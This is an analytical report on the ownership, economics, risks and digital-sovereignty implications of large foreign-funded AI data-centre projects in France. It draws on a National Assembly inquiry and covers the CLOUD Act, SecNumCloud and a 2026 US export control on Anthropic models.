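Different companies can own different parts of a data centre. At Eybens, near Grenoble, DataOne, whose shareholders are all European, owns the land, the building and the cooling system, while Core42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, owns the AI chips. In April 2026 Oreus, a start-up from Marseille, was finalising a contract to run those chips and sell the computing capacity to French businesses, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 34* (2026). Charles-Antoine Beyney, who runs DataOne, told the National Assembly inquiry that his company supplies electricity, chilled water and security, that customers can install whatever equipment they want, and that DataOne cannot see their data.

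Whether Eybens counts as French, European or Emirati depends on which layer of the project is meant. A project has six layers: the land and power supply, the building, the chips, the cloud service that rents out the computing, the AI model that runs on it, and the customer who uses the result. One company can provide several layers, as Amazon does when it runs its own cloud service in its own data centres.

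The layers also differ greatly in cost. Fabrice Coquio, who heads the French business of the American operator Digital Realty, told the inquiry that a data centre costs about €10 million per megawatt. For every euro his company invests, its clients spend four on hardware and software, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 43* (2026). Less than 20% of Digital Realty's share goes on construction, and the rest goes on electrical equipment, cooling and monitoring. So of every €100 spent on a site, less than €4 pays for the building and €80 pays for the clients' hardware and software. His clients include telecoms operators and public bodies, so the ratio for an AI campus may differ, but the owner of the building will often own less than half of the site's value.

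### Who holds each layer in the largest plans?

| Layer | SoftBank | Campus AI, Fouju | Brookfield, Escaudain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | EDF at Bouchain, the port at Dunkirk, not stated for Le Bosquel | Campus AI, which plans to sell plots to data-centre companies | A local authority, as of July 2026 |
| High-voltage connection | RTE | RTE | RTE |
| Building | SoftBank, with Sesterce as minority partner at Le Bosquel | Probably Khazna, an Emirati operator, for the first phase | Data4, with the construction firm BT Immo |
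| Chips | Nobody named | Nobody named | Data4's customers normally bring their own |
| Cloud service and AI model | Nobody named | Mistral, for its share | Nobody named |
| Customer | Hyperscalers, according to Son, but none by name | Mistral, for up to 200 MW; most of the rest is open | Nobody named |

Hardly any company has publicly committed to providing the chips or the services that depend on them. According to *President Macron and SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son Deliver Joint Statement in Paris* (2026), a transcript of the event at the Élysée, Son said that the €75 billion would pay for the data centres and that chips and systems would cost extra. This confirms that the sum excludes them, as SoftBank's cost per gigawatt already suggested.

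Son also said, "we have hyperscalers as our customers". He may have meant SoftBank's customers in general, since he went on to describe its American projects. SoftBank Group's list of possible users in France covers almost everyone: AI companies, cloud providers, other businesses, public institutions and research organisations.

State-owned EDF is offering a construction lease at Bouchain. Under French law, such leases run for 18 to 99 years, and the building normally passes to the landowner at the end. EDF could therefore end up owning SoftBank's data centre, though the facility may be old by then.

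MGX controls Campus AI, so the partnership is less equal than its promoters implied when they presented it as a "consortium of Franco-Emirati champions", a phrase reported by Petitjean (2026) in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France’s flagship sovereign data center*. According to Chatelain, Campus AI finds the land, arranges the grid connection and obtains the permits, then sells plots to data-centre companies. Those companies will probably own the computing capacity and choose the customers.

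Chatelain found no binding commitment to reserve the campus for European users, apart from Mistral's share and a partnership with the engineering school École Polytechnique. When she asked Bpifrance, a French public bank, why it had partnered with MGX, it cited, among other reasons, the fund's excellent access to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. MGX also owns shares in OpenAI. Bpifrance therefore helped set up the campus partly because its Emirati partner can bring in American tenants, which makes it hard to present the site mainly as a project for independence.

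Brookfield's plan is more conventional. Brookfield (2025) said that its subsidiary Data4 would lead as much as €15 billion of the €20 billion it first pledged. Oladimeji (2026) reports in *Data4 Chosen for €5bn Data Center Project in Northern France* that the local authority chose Data4 and BT Immo for Escaudain at the turn of the year. Data4 builds and runs the site, and its customers decide how to use the space. Brookfield invests largely on behalf of others, and Chatelain notes that managers of such funds typically keep about 2% of the money invested and 20% of the profits. Most of the remaining profit would go to investors outside Europe.

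### Who has reserved the electricity?

The best evidence so far on who is behind French data-centre projects comes from the inquiry, which gained access to developers' requests to connect to RTE's high-voltage network. This network supplies the large sites most likely to serve AI. Chatelain sorted the developers into five classes but published only totals, to protect commercial secrets, so outsiders cannot check how she classified a particular project.

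| Class of developer (MW reserved) | French | Other EU | American | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist data-centre developers and operators | 1,259 | 125 | 1,340 | 1,144 | 3,868 |
| Energy companies | 1,899 | – | – | – | 1,899 |
| Hyperscalers | – | – | 1,980 | – | 1,980 |
| Property and logistics developers | 3,300 | 310 | 880 | 1,930 | 6,420 |
| International investors | 125 | 50 | – | 580 | 755 |
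| All classes | 6,583 | 485 | 4,200 | 3,654 | 14,922 |

Developers from the European Union hold 47% of the reserved capacity, including 44% held by French developers. American companies hold 28%. These shares are far more favourable to Europe than the figure Chatelain emphasised, the 9% held by specialist French firms.

The 9% figure excludes French energy companies, property developers and investors. It also slightly overstates the French share, because 1,259 MW is 8.4% of the total and reaches 9% only if first rounded up to 1.3 GW. Cyrielle Chatelain's summary of the inquiry attributes the 9% to "French or European" specialists. Including the other EU firms brings the figure to 1,384 MW, or 9.3%, so the summary's description is more accurate than the full report's.

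This also explains Stetler's claim in UnHerd that only 1.4 GW out of 15 GW of planned investment was "of European origin". He attributed the figure to a French Senate report from July, but it matches the 1,384 MW in the National Assembly's report from the same month. He almost certainly named the wrong chamber and mistook the specialists' share for the whole European share, which is five times as large.

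Even so, the 47% overstates how much Europeans will control. Most of the French capacity belongs to energy and property companies that don't intend to run data centres themselves. Chatelain says the energy companies are preparing turnkey projects for future buyers. According to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*, EDF had identified four of its own sites with about 2 GW of available power. That is close to the 1,899 MW in the table. If EDF made the reservation for Bouchain, the table counts a future SoftBank data centre as French.

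The table also seems to omit SoftBank's planned 1,000 MW site at Le Bosquel, in the Somme. The Somme is not in Chatelain's list of the departments with the most reserved capacity, and all the departments missing from that list have only 914 MW between them. Counting the site as a Japanese project would reduce the European share to about 44%.

Europe's share of the pledged investment is much smaller than its share of reserved grid capacity. Chatelain lists about €95 billion of data-centre pledges from the February 2025 summit, of which €50 billion was Emirati, €15 billion Canadian and €12.4 billion American. French companies other than Data4 pledged €2.9 billion and the Swedish firm Evroc €4 billion, so the EU's share was about 7%. The two shares differ because reserving grid capacity, as French companies have done at many sites, costs very little, while a pledge implies that somebody will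 pay for construction.

### Who will get to use the computers?

The nationality of a data centre's owner is a poor guide to who uses it, as Digital Realty's French business shows. The business was part of Interxion, a European company, until Interxion merged with the Texas-based group in 2020. Coquio told the inquiry that the mix of clients did not change, and that Interxion had already served global technology companies alongside French firms and public bodies.

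Coquio estimated that about half of Digital Realty's clients in France come from outside Europe. In Marseille, where undersea cables connect Europe with Africa, the Middle East and Asia, he put the share of "foreign" clients at 60% to 70%. Chatelain's report changes "foreign" to "non-European". That reading is reasonable because Coquio was answering a question about non-European clients, but "foreign" could also include German or Dutch companies.

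Revenue is a better measure than the number of clients, since one hyperscaler can rent more space than hundreds of small firms. Digital Realty told the inquiry in writing that non-European companies provide 60% of its French revenue, including 45% from hyperscalers. The non-European share could be higher under a stricter definition, because Bleu, whose cloud runs on Microsoft technology, is counted as European.

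Chatelain expects hyperscalers to take most of the new capacity too. She argues that developers will let their buildings to whoever offers the best terms, and that hyperscalers can afford contracts worth tens of billions of euros. More than 9 GW belongs to companies outside the data-centre business, which have no reason to prefer a smaller European tenant. She cites Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company that agreed in March 2026 to supply Meta with $27 billion worth of computing across several sites. A European cloud company can therefore also end up working largely for an American one.

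Chatelain's argument is persuasive, but it is a forecast. Hyperscalers have reserved only 13% of the capacity in their own names, and tenants are not named in the grid data. Yet she writes in her heading that the projects will benefit hyperscalers "en grande majorité" (in the great majority). Chatelain is a Green deputy who wants to stop such projects, and she may have chosen the strongest wording her evidence allowed. Mistral's reservation at Fouju shows that a French company can secure a large block of computing capacity, although Mistral did so as a shareholder. Iliad, the French telecoms group, won the fast-track site at Montereau through its subsidiary OpCore.

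French organisations can use the computers in a data centre even if its tenant is American. A French hospital or manufacturer, for example, may rent computing from Amazon in a data centre near Paris. The customer gets the service and a faster connection, and Amazon keeps the profit.

The government has done little to influence who gets the space. By Chatelain's count, its data-centre task force was helping 57 companies, of which 21 were French, four came from elsewhere in the EU and 29 came from outside it, including 14 from the United States. She found no sign that officials prioritised projects with European users. They could do so most easily on the fast-track sites, where the state helps choose the developer before construction starts and could ask for a share of the capacity in return.

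### What stays in France?

The government expects 15,600 jobs from all 71 Choose France projects. The data centres account for most of the money but probably for a minority of the jobs. SoftBank's three sites would create just over 900 jobs, and its planned factories with Schneider Electric another 350, according to *Actus des entreprises*, a bulletin from the French chamber of commerce CFCI. SoftBank therefore accounts for 8% of the expected jobs and 48% of the €93 billion.

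The table compares permanent jobs with capacity. For Digital Realty, capacity means the 250 MW that its clients' equipment can draw, and the 1,900 jobs include contractors who work only for the company.

| Project or estimate | Permanent jobs | Jobs per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, first three sites | 900 | 29 |
| Estimate by a recruiter at Randstad | – | 30 |
| SoftBank and Sesterce, Le Bosquel | 400 | 40 |
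| Nebius, Béthune | 120 | 50 |
| Digital Realty France, own staff | 400 | 160 |
| Digital Realty France, with contractors | 1,900 | 760 |

Digital Realty employs so many more people per megawatt partly because it runs 17 smaller buildings, each with its own guards, cleaners and technicians. It also rents them to many clients, who send in their own staff. Between 120 and 170 people enter each of its Marseille data centres every day. The new AI campuses are far larger and may have only one or two tenants, so 30 to 50 jobs per 100 MW is the better guide. At that rate, the roughly 10 GW that companies pledged in 2026 would provide 3,000 to 5,000 permanent jobs.

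Construction employs more people, but only temporarily. Coquio said one site in Marseille would need 400 to 450 building workers for two years. SoftBank Group's promise of "thousands" of skilled jobs is plausible only if it includes construction and supplier jobs as well as permanent jobs at the data centres.

The two factories at Dunkirk could matter to French industry beyond their 350 jobs. SoftBank would make enclosures in one, and Schneider would assemble power modules in the other. Schneider's chief executive, Olivier Blum, said his company would help design and supply all the equipment, according to Daily Sabah's *SoftBank pledges to spend $87.5B on AI in France*. Judging by Coquio's figures, such equipment accounts for most of a developer's spending, so a French supplier could earn a good deal and later sell the same modules abroad. However, the plants will depend heavily on SoftBank's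 orders at first and would suffer if SoftBank stopped building after one or two sites.

Tax receipts look modest. Digital Realty, which expects about €500 million of revenue in France in 2026, pays nearly €4 million a year in corporation tax and will pay about €9 million in local taxes. If the Le Bosquel site paid local taxes at the same rate per megawatt of grid connection, it would contribute a little over €20 million a year, roughly twice SoftBank's one-off local fund. That would greatly increase a rural district's budget but hardly affect the national one. France's corporation tax receipts will depend on where each company records its profits.

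EDF's electricity sales are worth more. Running at 60% of capacity, SoftBank's first phase would use electricity worth roughly €900 million a year at the average price France earned on its exports in 2024. But France could export much of that electricity anyway, so the net gain is what SoftBank pays above the export price, plus the security of a long contract.

Chatelain argues that most of the value lies in selling the computing. Electricity is a small part of the cost, and France buys its AI chips from Nvidia. If a hyperscaler runs its service from a French data centre, France keeps the construction work, the operating jobs and the power sales, while most of the value leaves the EU. She thinks keeping most of it in Europe would require a European company to provide the AI service, using its own models or open ones, with at least some European finance. Mistral's part of Fouju fits this description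 fairly well, while a SoftBank building full of an American company's servers would fit it poorly.

### Who loses if demand for AI disappoints?

Defenders of foreign investment can reply that whoever takes most of the profit also takes most of the risk. Nobody knows how much computing Europe will need in 2031 or how much it will pay. If SoftBank builds 3.1 GW and cannot fill it, SoftBank and its partners take the first losses, followed by the lenders. A tenant with a long lease must keep paying rent even if its chips are idle, and those chips lose value within a few years. France had not spent €10 billion on the data centre it hoped to get from Fluidstack when the company abandoned the project in March 2026.

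A state-owned project would leave those losses with taxpayers. France's public debt already exceeds its annual economic output, and the state would have to borrow more. At an interest rate of 3.5%, borrowing €45 billion for SoftBank's first phase would cost about €1.6 billion a year, before the state bought any chips. The chips would probably cost more than the buildings, and the state would have to replace them regularly to stay competitive. Ministers would be betting a very large sum on one technology when hospitals and the armed forces also need the money.

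Foreign ownership also lets France benefit from some of the spending even if the investment fails. Builders and electricians will have earned their wages, and Schneider will have sold its equipment. This reply should especially persuade critics who fear an AI bubble, because the more likely a crash is, the better it is for France that someone else owns the data centres.

This argument is a good answer to those who want the French state to take SoftBank's place. It is less effective against critics who object to the terms, because France could let foreigners take the risk and still ask for more in return for its land and grid capacity. The financial risk is also not entirely foreign, since some of SoftBank's lenders may be French banks. The French investment firm Ardian backs both DataOne and Verne's project near Paris, and Bpifrance has public money in Campus AI.

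### What risks stay with the public?

A developer pays RTE, the French grid operator, about 30% of the cost of its connection in advance and owes the rest as the work proceeds. If the project fails halfway, RTE may have to recover its money from a project company with few other assets. RTE also pays to strengthen the wider network and recovers the cost through charges on all electricity users. Large new customers can lower everyone's share of those charges, but only if they use enough power. Chatelain adds that this also requires them to pay the full network tariff and contribute at least as much as the extra reinforcement costs.

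When reserved power goes unused, the public loses the jobs and taxes of any factory that has to wait for a connection, though this loss is less visible. If a large customer fails, EDF can sell the electricity to someone else, but it may get a lower price if other AI companies are closing data centres at the same time.

A finished building with a working high-voltage connection should be fairly easy to sell. The first investor would take a heavy loss, but the buyer, perhaps a European company that could not have afforded to build the site, might get cheap computing capacity. AI campuses may be harder to reuse than ordinary data centres, though. Coquio, who still runs the building he opened at Aubervilliers in 1999, told the inquiry that sites dedicated to a single client do not last as well. His own business is shared sites, so he has an interest in saying this, but a building with many tenants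 can more easily survive losing one.

Half-built sites would be the worst outcome for local people. Bouchain and Escaudain were already industrial land, and another company could try to build there. At Fouju, according to the local deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin, the fields of beet and wheat had disappeared before the developers had a building permit. The plans include 613 backup generators and 680 cooling units. If the investors left after installing some of them, the district would have lost good farmland and need to find someone to finish the campus or clear it away.

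## Does foreign ownership undermine digital sovereignty?

In SoftBank Group's press release announcing its French plan, Roland Lescure, the economy minister, said the plan "contributes to our goal of digital sovereignty". Chatelain wrote in *Une enquête sur nos vulnérabilités*, a booklet on her inquiry's findings, that putting data centres in France does not guarantee sovereignty. They meant different things by the word, so their statements hardly contradict each other.

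### Five meanings of one phrase

People in this debate use "digital sovereignty" in at least five senses. SoftBank's plan satisfies some of them and fails others.

| Meaning | What a country needs | Who relies on it | SoftBank's French plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Machines on its own soil | The government and SoftBank | Satisfies it |
| Legal control of data | Providers that no foreign court can order to hand data over | The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI | Depends on the tenant |
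| Ownership | French or European owners | Critics on the left and the right | Fails, apart from Sesterce's minority share at Le Bosquel |
| Freedom from being cut off | Services that no foreign government or company can stop | The European Commission and Chatelain | Depends on the tenant and the AI model |
| Home-grown technology | European chips, software and models | Harrison Stetler in UnHerd | Mostly fails, though Schneider's electrical equipment is French |

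A project can easily keep data in France without protecting it from American courts, or do the reverse. If a French hospital stores its records with Amazon near Paris, an American court can still give Amazon orders. If the hospital used a German provider in Frankfurt, the records would leave France but would be safer from American courts.

SoftBank's announcements in May switched between these meanings. The head of EDF called French electricity "sovereign", and SoftBank promised a more local supply chain. In a separate SoftBank Group release, the founders of Sesterce spoke of "the future of sovereign AI infrastructure in Europe" about a site where a Japanese company holds the majority.

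### What location gives France

Lescure praised the project's French partners but did not otherwise explain how it would serve sovereignty. Ministers questioned by deputies about Fouju had given a fuller argument, which was that machines on French soil fall under European law.

The French state does have some power over foreign-owned data centres on its soil. Its inspectors can enter a building in the Somme, and its courts can order the owner to keep it running and send bailiffs if the owner refuses. In an emergency the state could even take the building over. It can do none of this to a data centre in Virginia. Chatelain wants to stop most of the projects, but she still calls location a necessary condition for control over data. She thinks that if AI becomes vital to running the country, having the machines in France may be the only way to keep some control over it.

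The argument is weaker for personal data. European data protection law already covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Europe, wherever they keep their servers. Moving the servers to France makes the law easier to enforce but does not extend it much. An American company that moves its servers there must still obey American law, which may conflict with European law.

In *AI landlord*, written for the trade site RCR Wireless, Blackman (2026) called the French approach "a sovereign hosting strategy rather than sovereign ownership of the AI stack". By the stack he meant all the layers from the building up to the model. He was fairly sympathetic. He thought France's real bargaining power came from energy, and that the absence of an American cloud company or model developer from SoftBank's announcement might be significant.

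SoftBank is Japanese, but it gives France less distance from the United States than its nationality suggests. It is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and it plans to build in France with SB Energy, an American company in which OpenAI invested $500 million this year, as Blackman also reported. SoftBank would have a lot to lose if Washington put pressure on it.

### How the US CLOUD Act works

The critics' legal argument rests mainly on two American laws. The better known is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which deals with criminal investigations. Before it, American investigators who wanted data from a server in France often had to ask the French authorities for help, which was slow. Chatelain's account of the law, and of the evidence that American companies gave her inquiry, suggests that a request now goes roughly like this:

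1. American investigators obtain a warrant or a judge's authorisation.
2. They serve it on a company that is subject to American law. The server's location makes no difference if the company owns, holds or controls the data.
3. The company can object. Microsoft says it has promised its customers in their contracts that it will challenge such requests in court. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says it tries to redirect investigators to the customer.
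4. If the judge upholds the request, the company has to comply. Google's representative told the inquiry that Google Cloud cooperates when a judge asks it to. The others avoided a clear answer.
5. The company hands over the data. The person concerned may never find out, and no European court reviews the decision.

At a hearing in 2025, French senators asked a Microsoft legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach foreign authorities without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not.

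Published cases involving companies are rare. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 5,587 requests about its users from American authorities, including 115 for content stored outside the United States. It disclosed business customers' content stored abroad in response to three warrants, and one of those customers was European. AWS says it disclosed no such content.

Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told the inquiry that Microsoft had never given a foreign government the data of a French public-sector customer, and that there had been one case involving a private company in three years. Microsoft's reports list a European company in each half of 2025, so there were probably two cases, unless both reports refer to the same one.

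On these numbers, a French manufacturer is unlikely to lose its designs to an American prosecutor. But the numbers cover only the content of companies' files. They exclude private individuals and metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, which can be just as revealing.

They also exclude most activity under the other law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 lets the American government monitor foreigners outside the United States for national security reasons, with the help of American technology companies. A special court reviews the programme each year but does not review individual targets. Companies may publish the number of requests only in broad ranges. For the first half of 2025, Google reported fewer than 500 requests for content worldwide, covering at least 177,500 accounts, or more than 350 accounts per request on average. Outsiders cannot tell how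 many of those accounts belonged to people in France.

### Can encryption solve the problem?

American cloud companies reply that they cannot hand over customers' data if they are unable to read it. They encrypt it, and some let the customer or a French company such as Thales keep the key.

Vincent Strubel, who runs ANSSI, told the inquiry that encryption is not enough. A computer usually has to decrypt data before processing it, so the key must be in the cloud at that moment, within the provider's reach. This applies to AI because a model usually needs the unencrypted text of a question to generate an answer.

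A newer technique, confidential computing, is meant to close the gap by processing data in a sealed part of the chip that even the cloud company's administrators cannot open. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all offer a version of it. Strubel considers it not reliable or widely usable enough to replace trust in the provider. Chatelain adds that an American court might order a company to bypass its own protections. It is uncertain whether a court would go that far, and the technology may improve, so her objection is strongest for data that must stay secret for decades.

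### What SecNumCloud does and does not prevent

ANSSI's answer is to look at who the provider is. Its SecNumCloud label has technical requirements, but it also sets limits on ownership:

- The provider must have its headquarters in the European Union.
- No single shareholder from outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its capital, and all of them together may hold no more than 39%.
- Non-European shareholders may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board.
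- Non-European suppliers must have no access to customers' data.
- The provider must be able to run the service by itself.

A provider that meets these conditions has no American parent company for a court to pressure, and its American suppliers have no data to hand over. This protects against the CLOUD Act much more than the location of its servers does.

However, Strubel pointed out that the label means a cloud provider protects its customers from others, not from itself. The label also does not make the provider technically independent. A company like Bleu, which relies on Microsoft technology, could keep its customers' data away from American investigators and still depend on Microsoft for updates. Chatelain treats the loss of updates as a separate danger, since unpatched software soon becomes unsafe.

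SecNumCloud's ownership limits apply to the cloud provider, while the landlord seems to count only as a supplier. Bleu already rents space from Digital Realty, whose parent is American. So in principle, a provider with the SecNumCloud label could rent part of a SoftBank building despite SoftBank's nationality, if SoftBank wanted such a tenant.

### Being cut off

Losing access to a service can do more damage than having someone read the data. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, experienced this after the United States sanctioned him in August 2025. He had authorised arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, including the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions forbid American companies and their subsidiaries to supply him with goods or services.

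Guillou told the inquiry that Booking and Expedia had cancelled his hotel reservations and that he had lost access to the large music and film platforms. Google's representative confirmed that Guillou could no longer open a Gmail account. Guillou was living and working in Europe, and moving the companies' servers to France would not have helped him.

His case also suggests that European ownership might not solve the problem. According to Chatelain, some European banks and insurers applied the American sanctions too, because they feared trouble in the American market. An EU regulation can forbid European companies from obeying foreign sanctions, but the European Commission has not activated it for the judges. A European cloud company with many American customers might also comply with American sanctions.

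### The June 2026 ban on foreign users

On 12 June, eleven days after the Choose France summit, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. He put its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls covering everywhere outside the United States and all foreigners inside it, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners working on computer security. The US government's order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the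 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify flaws in software. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and the order was a misunderstanding.

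The ban lasted 18 days. The American government restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Users worldwide regained Fable 5 the next day, but Anthropic and the government were still discussing when to give foreign security partners access to Mythos 5, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The company added a filter against the technique Amazon had found. It also promised the government earlier access to future models that matter for national security, so that officials could test them before release.

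Lawyers at the American firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the order could also affect software that calls the models in the background, such as a sales system or a programming tool. Most of the staff at a French company might therefore not have known that it used Fable 5 until something stopped working.

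The order applied based on the user's nationality, regardless of where the computers were. If Fable 5 had been running at Le Bosquel for a French customer, that customer would still have lost access to it, though France would have kept the building, the electricity and perhaps the chips.

Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, said the other G7 countries were "quite annoyed and upset". He thought the United States was starting to use its AI as a weapon against its allies, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Making China the elephant in the room'*. Chatelain likewise cites the ban as proof that the threat of a cut-off is real. (One passage of her report dates it to July, which is a slip.)

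The order looks more like a hurried response to a security scare than an attempt to coerce anyone. It was not aimed at France, it affected Americans as well, and people could switch to other models, including Anthropic's older ones. Still, a French company with a deadline in those 18 days would have had the same problem whatever the motive, and the US government now knows that it can issue such an order and have it obeyed within hours.

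The American government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). France had limited access even before the ban. Strubel told the inquiry in April that ANSSI did not have Mythos and had to judge its abilities from other people's accounts.

Macron responded at the G7 summit on 17 June by leading talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, and he discussed the options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Negotiating may be the quickest way to get French hospitals and companies the best tools, but their access would depend on permission that the American government could withdraw.

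Data centres in France would be more useful in such a crisis if French companies could use them to run other models. ChatGPT has about 22 million users in France and Mistral's assistant about 4 million, according to a government survey that Chatelain cites. If ChatGPT suddenly disappeared, Mistral might have several times as many people to serve, and it would need far more computers. This is a good argument for building more capacity in France, including with foreign money, but only if Mistral could get access to it. An American tenant with a long lease would have little reason to give it up.

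### Three kinds of owner

A foreign owner's power depends on how much of the data centre it controls. The table compares three plausible arrangements. In the first, SoftBank owns the building and an American cloud company rents it. In the second, an Emirati company owns both the building and the chips. In the third, a French company runs American chips itself.

| | SoftBank building, American tenant | Emirati building and chips | French operator, American chips |
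|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the data? | The tenant, and American authorities through it | Whoever runs the chips | The operator |
| Who could cut the service? | The tenant, if it chose to or if Washington ordered it | The owner of the chips | The operator; Washington could stop new chips and updates |
| Who could refuse access in a crisis? | The tenant | The owner, perhaps under pressure from Abu Dhabi or Washington | The operator, which French authorities can reach |

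If SoftBank, a Japanese company, owned a data centre with an American tenant, SoftBank would probably be the lesser worry. A landlord that supplies only power, cooling and security cannot see its tenants' data, as DataOne told the inquiry about its own business. The foreign laws that worry Chatelain are American and Chinese, and she cites no Japanese equivalent. SoftBank could in theory switch off the electricity, but it would lose its rent, and a French court could order it to restore the supply. A court would find it much harder to undo a decision by the tenant's head office in Seattle to disable an account or withdraw a model.

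MGX, an Emirati fund, has ties to the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, so a foreign government is closer to its decisions than to SoftBank's. The French and Emirati governments agreed on the Campus AI partnership directly, in February 2025. France can therefore take complaints to the Emirati government, but a diplomatic dispute could also affect the data centre. MGX would have to consider the US government as well, because it has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and has an agreement with Microsoft to invest in AI infrastructure.

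The risk varies between Emirati projects. At Eybens, Core42 owns the chips, so it could try to take them back or refuse to renew the contract with Oreus, the French company due to run them. At Fouju, Mistral will run its own AI services, so MGX would have little more access to Mistral's data than any other landlord.

**A French operator with American chips** is the safest of the three options, although it is not independent. The American government could block exports of new chips, and the supplier could stop updating the software that runs them, but the chips already installed would keep working. The operator would fall behind over several years, giving it and the French government time to find an alternative. With an American cloud service or model, access could end overnight, as it did on 12 June.

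The tenant therefore matters more than the landlord for all three questions. Iliad's site at Montereau has a French owner, but if Iliad rented it to Amazon, French users would face the same risks as in a SoftBank building. Mistral's computers at Fouju will be on an Emirati-controlled campus but should still be among the better protected in the country.

Foreign ownership still affects digital sovereignty indirectly, because the owner chooses the tenant. A French owner might also prefer a large American company, but the French state would have more ways to influence that choice.

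### Should the law favour European companies?

Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, proposed an amendment to the simplification law that would have reserved the status of "project of major national interest" for European companies. The National Assembly adopted it, but the joint committee that settles differences between the two chambers removed it. Chatelain blames a lobbying campaign by large technology companies and concludes that the law was meant to attract foreign investment, not to strengthen European sovereignty.

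As a result, the state can give an American company's data centre every advantage of the status. These include formal recognition that the project serves "imperative reasons of major public interest" (w.media, *SoftBank to invest €75 billion in AI Data Center buildouts across France*).

Latombe's rule would not have banned foreign data centres. SoftBank could still have built at Le Bosquel, but under ordinary planning procedures, which might have delayed it by a year or more. If the rule applied only to the developer, a French company could also have used the status to put up a building for Microsoft. A condition on who uses the computers would have served the aim better, though developers often don't know their tenants when they apply.

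Chatelain wants to go much further. She proposes a moratorium on data centres developed by non-European companies, investment funds or property companies, and on any project not meant for European users. She leaves the government to work out how to do this legally, and admits that critics will say it sends investors a bad signal.

The proposal is broad, since by her own figures those three groups and the hyperscalers hold about 11.6 GW of the 14.9 GW of reserved grid capacity, or 78%. That includes 3.3 GW held by French property developers. Much of the rest belongs to French energy companies, which may sell their sites to foreign buyers. A strict moratorium could therefore stop nearly every project except those of European data-centre specialists, and leave France with fewer machines, both French-owned and foreign-owned.

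Her longer-term proposal is easier to defend. Developers of AI data centres could need a permit that depends on three conditions: immunity from non-European law, good environmental performance, and access for a range of AI models and uses, including research. These conditions would cover how a data centre will operate as well as who is building it. Immunity from non-European law would still be very hard to achieve for any building with an American cloud tenant, so the government would have to decide whether it wanted such tenants at all. It might reasonably require only part of each campus to meet that condition.

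### Keeping French companies French

A rule favouring French companies helps little if a foreign buyer can acquire them afterwards. Mistral already has American shareholders. The government plans to give a million civil servants an assistant based on Mistral's models, and the armed forces use its systems, so a sale would now affect the state directly.

Chatelain suggests that the state hold a "golden share" in Mistral and in ChapsVision, the company replacing Palantir in French intelligence. This would let the state oppose the sale of strategic assets and approve or reject large new shareholders, even with a very small stake. Mistral could still raise money abroad, which it probably has to do.

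Parliament would first have to change the law, because the present rules cover only companies that existed by January 2018, and Mistral was founded in 2023. The state would also have to raise its stake in Mistral from the roughly 2% that Bpifrance owns to the required 5%. Investors may pay less for a company that the government can prevent them from selling, although Chatelain thinks the prospect of more public contracts would offset this.

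She also proposes a clause in contracts for essential public software. If a non-European company took over the supplier, the French state would automatically receive a free and permanent licence to the software. The clause would protect the service regardless of who owned the supplier.

### The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

France is limited in what it can do alone, partly because its public buyers may not favour French or even European suppliers. On 3 June 2026, two days after the Choose France summit, the European Commission published a Tech Sovereignty package with proposals to expand European-owned chip production and cloud infrastructure (Scott, 2026, *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*). Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not depend on others for the technologies "that keep our hospitals running". She was talking about the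 danger of being cut off, and foreign-controlled data centres do little to reduce it.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create a common European standard for cloud services that takes sovereignty into account. France currently relies on SecNumCloud for this. Chatelain is counting on the act, and decided against proposing a new French standard for most sectors because of the discussions in Brussels. She made an exception for health data, which she wants stored and processed in Europe by providers with majority European ownership.

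The act's effect will depend on details that EU governments and the European Parliament still have to settle. American cloud companies could not meet the standard directly if it limited ownership as SecNumCloud does. They could meet one that required only European servers and good encryption, but it would add little to what Lescure already claims for SoftBank.

Even a strict standard for cloud services would not stop SoftBank from building data centres in France, but it could change who wants to rent space in them. European cloud companies might win more contracts from governments and hospitals across the EU. They could then sign longer leases, and lenders would have more reason to accept them as tenants in place of Amazon or Microsoft.

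## Could France and Europe pay for their own computing capacity?

Critics who object to foreign-owned data centres imply that Europeans could build some themselves, which Europeans already do on a much smaller scale. In March 2026 Mistral AI announced that it had borrowed $830 million from banks to equip a 44 MW data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia chips. It has also promised €1.2 billion for a site in Sweden, which it plans to open in 2027.

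The Associated Press report *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) ranks Mistral's Paris campus, at Bruyères-le-Châtel, among the largest AI data centres in the EU. SoftBank's first phase would be about 70 times its size, which shows how little Europe has built so far.

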